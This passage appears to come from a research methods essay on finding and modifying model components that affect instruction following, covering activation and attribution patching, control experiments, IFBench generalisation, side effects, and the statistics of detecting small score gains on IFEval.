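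Senthil Kumar used patching on IFEval constraints that Qwen3 models met with built-in reasoning but failed without it, or the reverse. He copied the output of one layer's attention or feed-forward network from the passing run into the failing run, for the prompt tokens only. The model then wrote a new answer, which the IFEval program scored. For constraints that depend on exact local form, 52% of failures were repaired by at least one such copy, compared with 31% for constraints that require counting or coordination. This difference is consistent with counting and coordination depending more on computation after the prompt, which copying prompt activations can't restore.

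However, when any copy repaired a failure, more than three-quarters of the copies tried for that failure also repaired it. This may be because the information is spread widely through the network, or because almost any disturbance can change a borderline answer. Copying activations from an unrelated prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

### Estimating the effects with gradients

Exact patching requires a separate run for every neuron, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

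$$\hat\Delta=g\,\delta,\qquad g=\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Ernst and colleagues used the same kind of product for their first estimates in DSI. According to *AtP* (2024), scoring any number of components on one pair of prompts takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to single feed-forward neurons.

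The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same as the activation changes. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 in the failing run and 3 in the working one, and its gradient is 0.2, so the estimated effect is 0.4. If the gradient falls steadily to −0.1 as the activation rises to 3, its average is 0.05 and the true effect is only 0.1.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of this error to the way later parts of the network respond to the change. They compute how quickly the gradient changes, $h$, and compare the resulting correction with the estimate:

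$$R=\frac{\left|\tfrac12 h\,\delta^2\right|}{|g\,\delta|}$$

In the example, $h$ is −0.15, so the correction is −0.3 and $R$ is 0.75. An $R$ near 0 means the estimate is probably sound, while an $R$ near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Zhang and Wang correct only the components with a high $R$.

Gradient-based estimates can agree poorly with exact patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports an $R^2$ of 0.27 between the two, so the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects. In one of the robot-control models in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), the correlation was close to zero. The experimenter should therefore use the gradient only to shortlist components, then patch those exactly, as Sun and colleagues did. The model should also generate complete new answers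 during exact patching, because a change in one token's probability may not affect whether it follows the instruction.

Experts need a different approach. When the router leaves an expert out, that expert produces no output, so an ordinary gradient can't measure the effect of running it. Qwen1.5-MoE has 60 routed experts in each of its 24 layers, few enough to test all 1,440 one at a time by adjusting their router scores.

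The experimenter should also test a set of neurons of the same size chosen by SPARCOM's frequency rule. Otherwise, the experiment could show that some neurons are useful, but not that the ones SPARCOM selects are.

### Tuning the change and limiting where it applies

The experimenter should divide the prompts into three separate groups for selecting components, tuning and the final test. All versions of a request belong in the same group. The experimenter tries several intervention strengths, including no change, on the tuning prompts and fixes the best one before running the final test. Components can interact, so the experimenter has to tune the whole set together.

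An intervention that suppresses commas should operate only when the prompt bans them. A small classifier could detect the ban and switch the intervention on, and its mistakes should count in the final score. The intervention's strength could also vary by token within an answer, as in Heyman and Vandeputte's steering method. The test should include prompts with no ban and prompts that ask for a comma-separated list, where a badly targeted intervention would do obvious harm.

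### Controls

Each control rules out a different explanation for a gain:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model, run twice | Answers vary by chance |
| Random components from the same layers, with similar activity | Any change of this size would help |
| Steering vector with a tuned strength | Shifting the whole layer works as well |
| Reworded or repeated instruction | The prompt was unclear or gave the instruction too little weight |
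| Training with an equal budget | The examples would help however the experimenter used them |

The experimenter should tune the strength of the intervention separately for the random components, because Wang and Veitch found that optimised changes to random attention heads often worked as well as changes to chosen ones. The experimenter should also draw perhaps twenty random sets and compare their results with those of the selected set. Experiments that train the selected components need random controls too, since Mondal and colleagues got almost the same results from training random neurons as from training language-specific ones.

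An equal budget means the same examples, about the same number of adjustable values and the same number of settings tried. If the intervention adjusts 64 strengths, a LoRA run that trains millions of weights isn't an equal comparison, though it still shows what ordinary training can achieve.

The intervention should also run on top of the best prompt, to show whether it adds anything.

### Unfamiliar constraints and side effects

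A gain on the constraint used to select components may not extend to other constraints. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench to test whether models can follow unfamiliar constraints. It has 300 prompts and 58 types of constraint, none of which are among IFEval's 25. One requires a ratio of two statements to each question, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The team added the constraints to previously unreleased requests from real users, and human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. As with IFEval, a program gives each model strict and loose scores.

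The same model can score very differently on the two benchmarks. Tülu 3 8B, an open instruction-tuned model, scored 82.4% on IFEval but only 28.9% on IFBench. *LIFT* (2026) classifies IFBench's constraints as applying to the whole answer, so instructions about a single section would need another test.

There is no obvious reason why neurons chosen for a constraint on commas would help a model follow one on alphabetical order. To show that an intervention improves instruction following in general, researchers therefore need to choose components using some constraints and raise compliance on others. If they claim to improve compliance with only one constraint, it is enough that IFBench scores don't fall.

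Ordinary training has already raised instruction-following scores while lowering general answer quality. Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded a version of Tülu 3 whenever its answers passed the checks for a separate set of training constraints. Its score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval, whose constraints were part of the training, and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. But its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, which measures general answer quality. In an extreme case, the model received a pricing problem along with demands for certain keywords and at least 972 words, and it repeated the keywords without addressing the problem.

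Pyatkin and colleagues measured this trade-off by having GPT-4.1 rate each answer against the request with the constraint removed. The same method would work here, and the experimenter should add a fluency score and tests of knowledge, mathematics and code.

### How large a gain the test can detect

A score on a fixed set of prompts is only an estimate of how a model would do on similar prompts. For pass-or-fail scores, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of prompts. At 70% accuracy on IFEval's 541 prompts, this is

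$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{541}}\approx 0.0197$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.9 percentage points, on either side of the score. A one-point gain is about five prompts, so a single score of 71% isn't enough evidence that an intervention improved a model that scored 70% before.

Comparing the same prompts before and after the change is more informative, because prompts that are easy or hard in both runs cancel out. If the change fixes $b$ failed prompts and breaks $c$ successful ones, the gain is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is approximately

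$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

These invented results all start from 379 passes out of 541:

| Fixed | Broken | Gain | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 22 | 1.1 points | −1.5 to +3.7 | −4.3 to +6.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.1 points | +0.2 to +2.0 | −4.3 to +6.5 |
| 45 | 20 | 4.6 points | +1.7 to +7.5 | −0.7 to +9.9 |

Comparing results on the same prompts before and after the intervention shows a clear 4.6-point gain, even though the unpaired interval includes zero. This paired comparison can detect a one-point gain only if almost no prompts that passed before now fail. Its interval is also rough when as few as six prompts change result.

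Real interventions may change the outcomes of many more prompts. When Senthil Kumar switched on reasoning in Qwen3-8B, about 28 prompts went from fail to pass and 35 from pass to fail. The paired interval for the difference runs from −4.2 to +1.6 points, so the result is consistent with no overall effect. If the outcomes of 10% of prompts change, an experimenter needs about 7,800 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain, but about 870 for a three-point gain.

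Sampling several answers to each prompt and averaging their scores also makes small differences easier to detect. Wang (2025) estimates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that on HumanEval's 164 coding problems, pairing two models' scores on each problem and averaging over answers reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. But several wordings of one request don't count as independent prompts. Miller found that accounting for related questions could triple the standard error.

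The limit on acceptable side effects needs to be set before the test, an approach that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also takes. If the largest acceptable loss in mathematics is one point, the whole confidence interval for the change in score has to lie above −1. A small test that finds no significant loss may be too imprecise to detect one.

### Results for and against

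The best support for using instruction-specific components would be if modifying the ones SPARCOM selects improved instruction following even on prompts that already state the instruction clearly. The gain would have to be larger than the gains from the tuned random sets and remain when the intervention is added to the best prompt, with side effects within the limits. If the intervention only matched a steering vector, that would show that the neurons can be modified usefully, but not that they are worth looking for. Repeating the result in a second model family would make it much more convincing.

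If modifying the neurons with the largest causal effect helps but modifying the ones SPARCOM selects doesn't, then the intervention works, but activity while the model reads is a poor way to choose which neurons to modify. If random sets do equally well, the gain comes from the tuning, not the selection. It would also count against the approach if the gain disappeared when the prompt repeated the instruction.

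A result near zero counts against modifying these components only if the confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude a useful gain. Even then, the result applies only to the constraint, model and kinds of change tested. Failing to enforce a ban on commas would be more discouraging than failing to enforce a word limit, because a constant change is poorly suited to enforcing a word limit.
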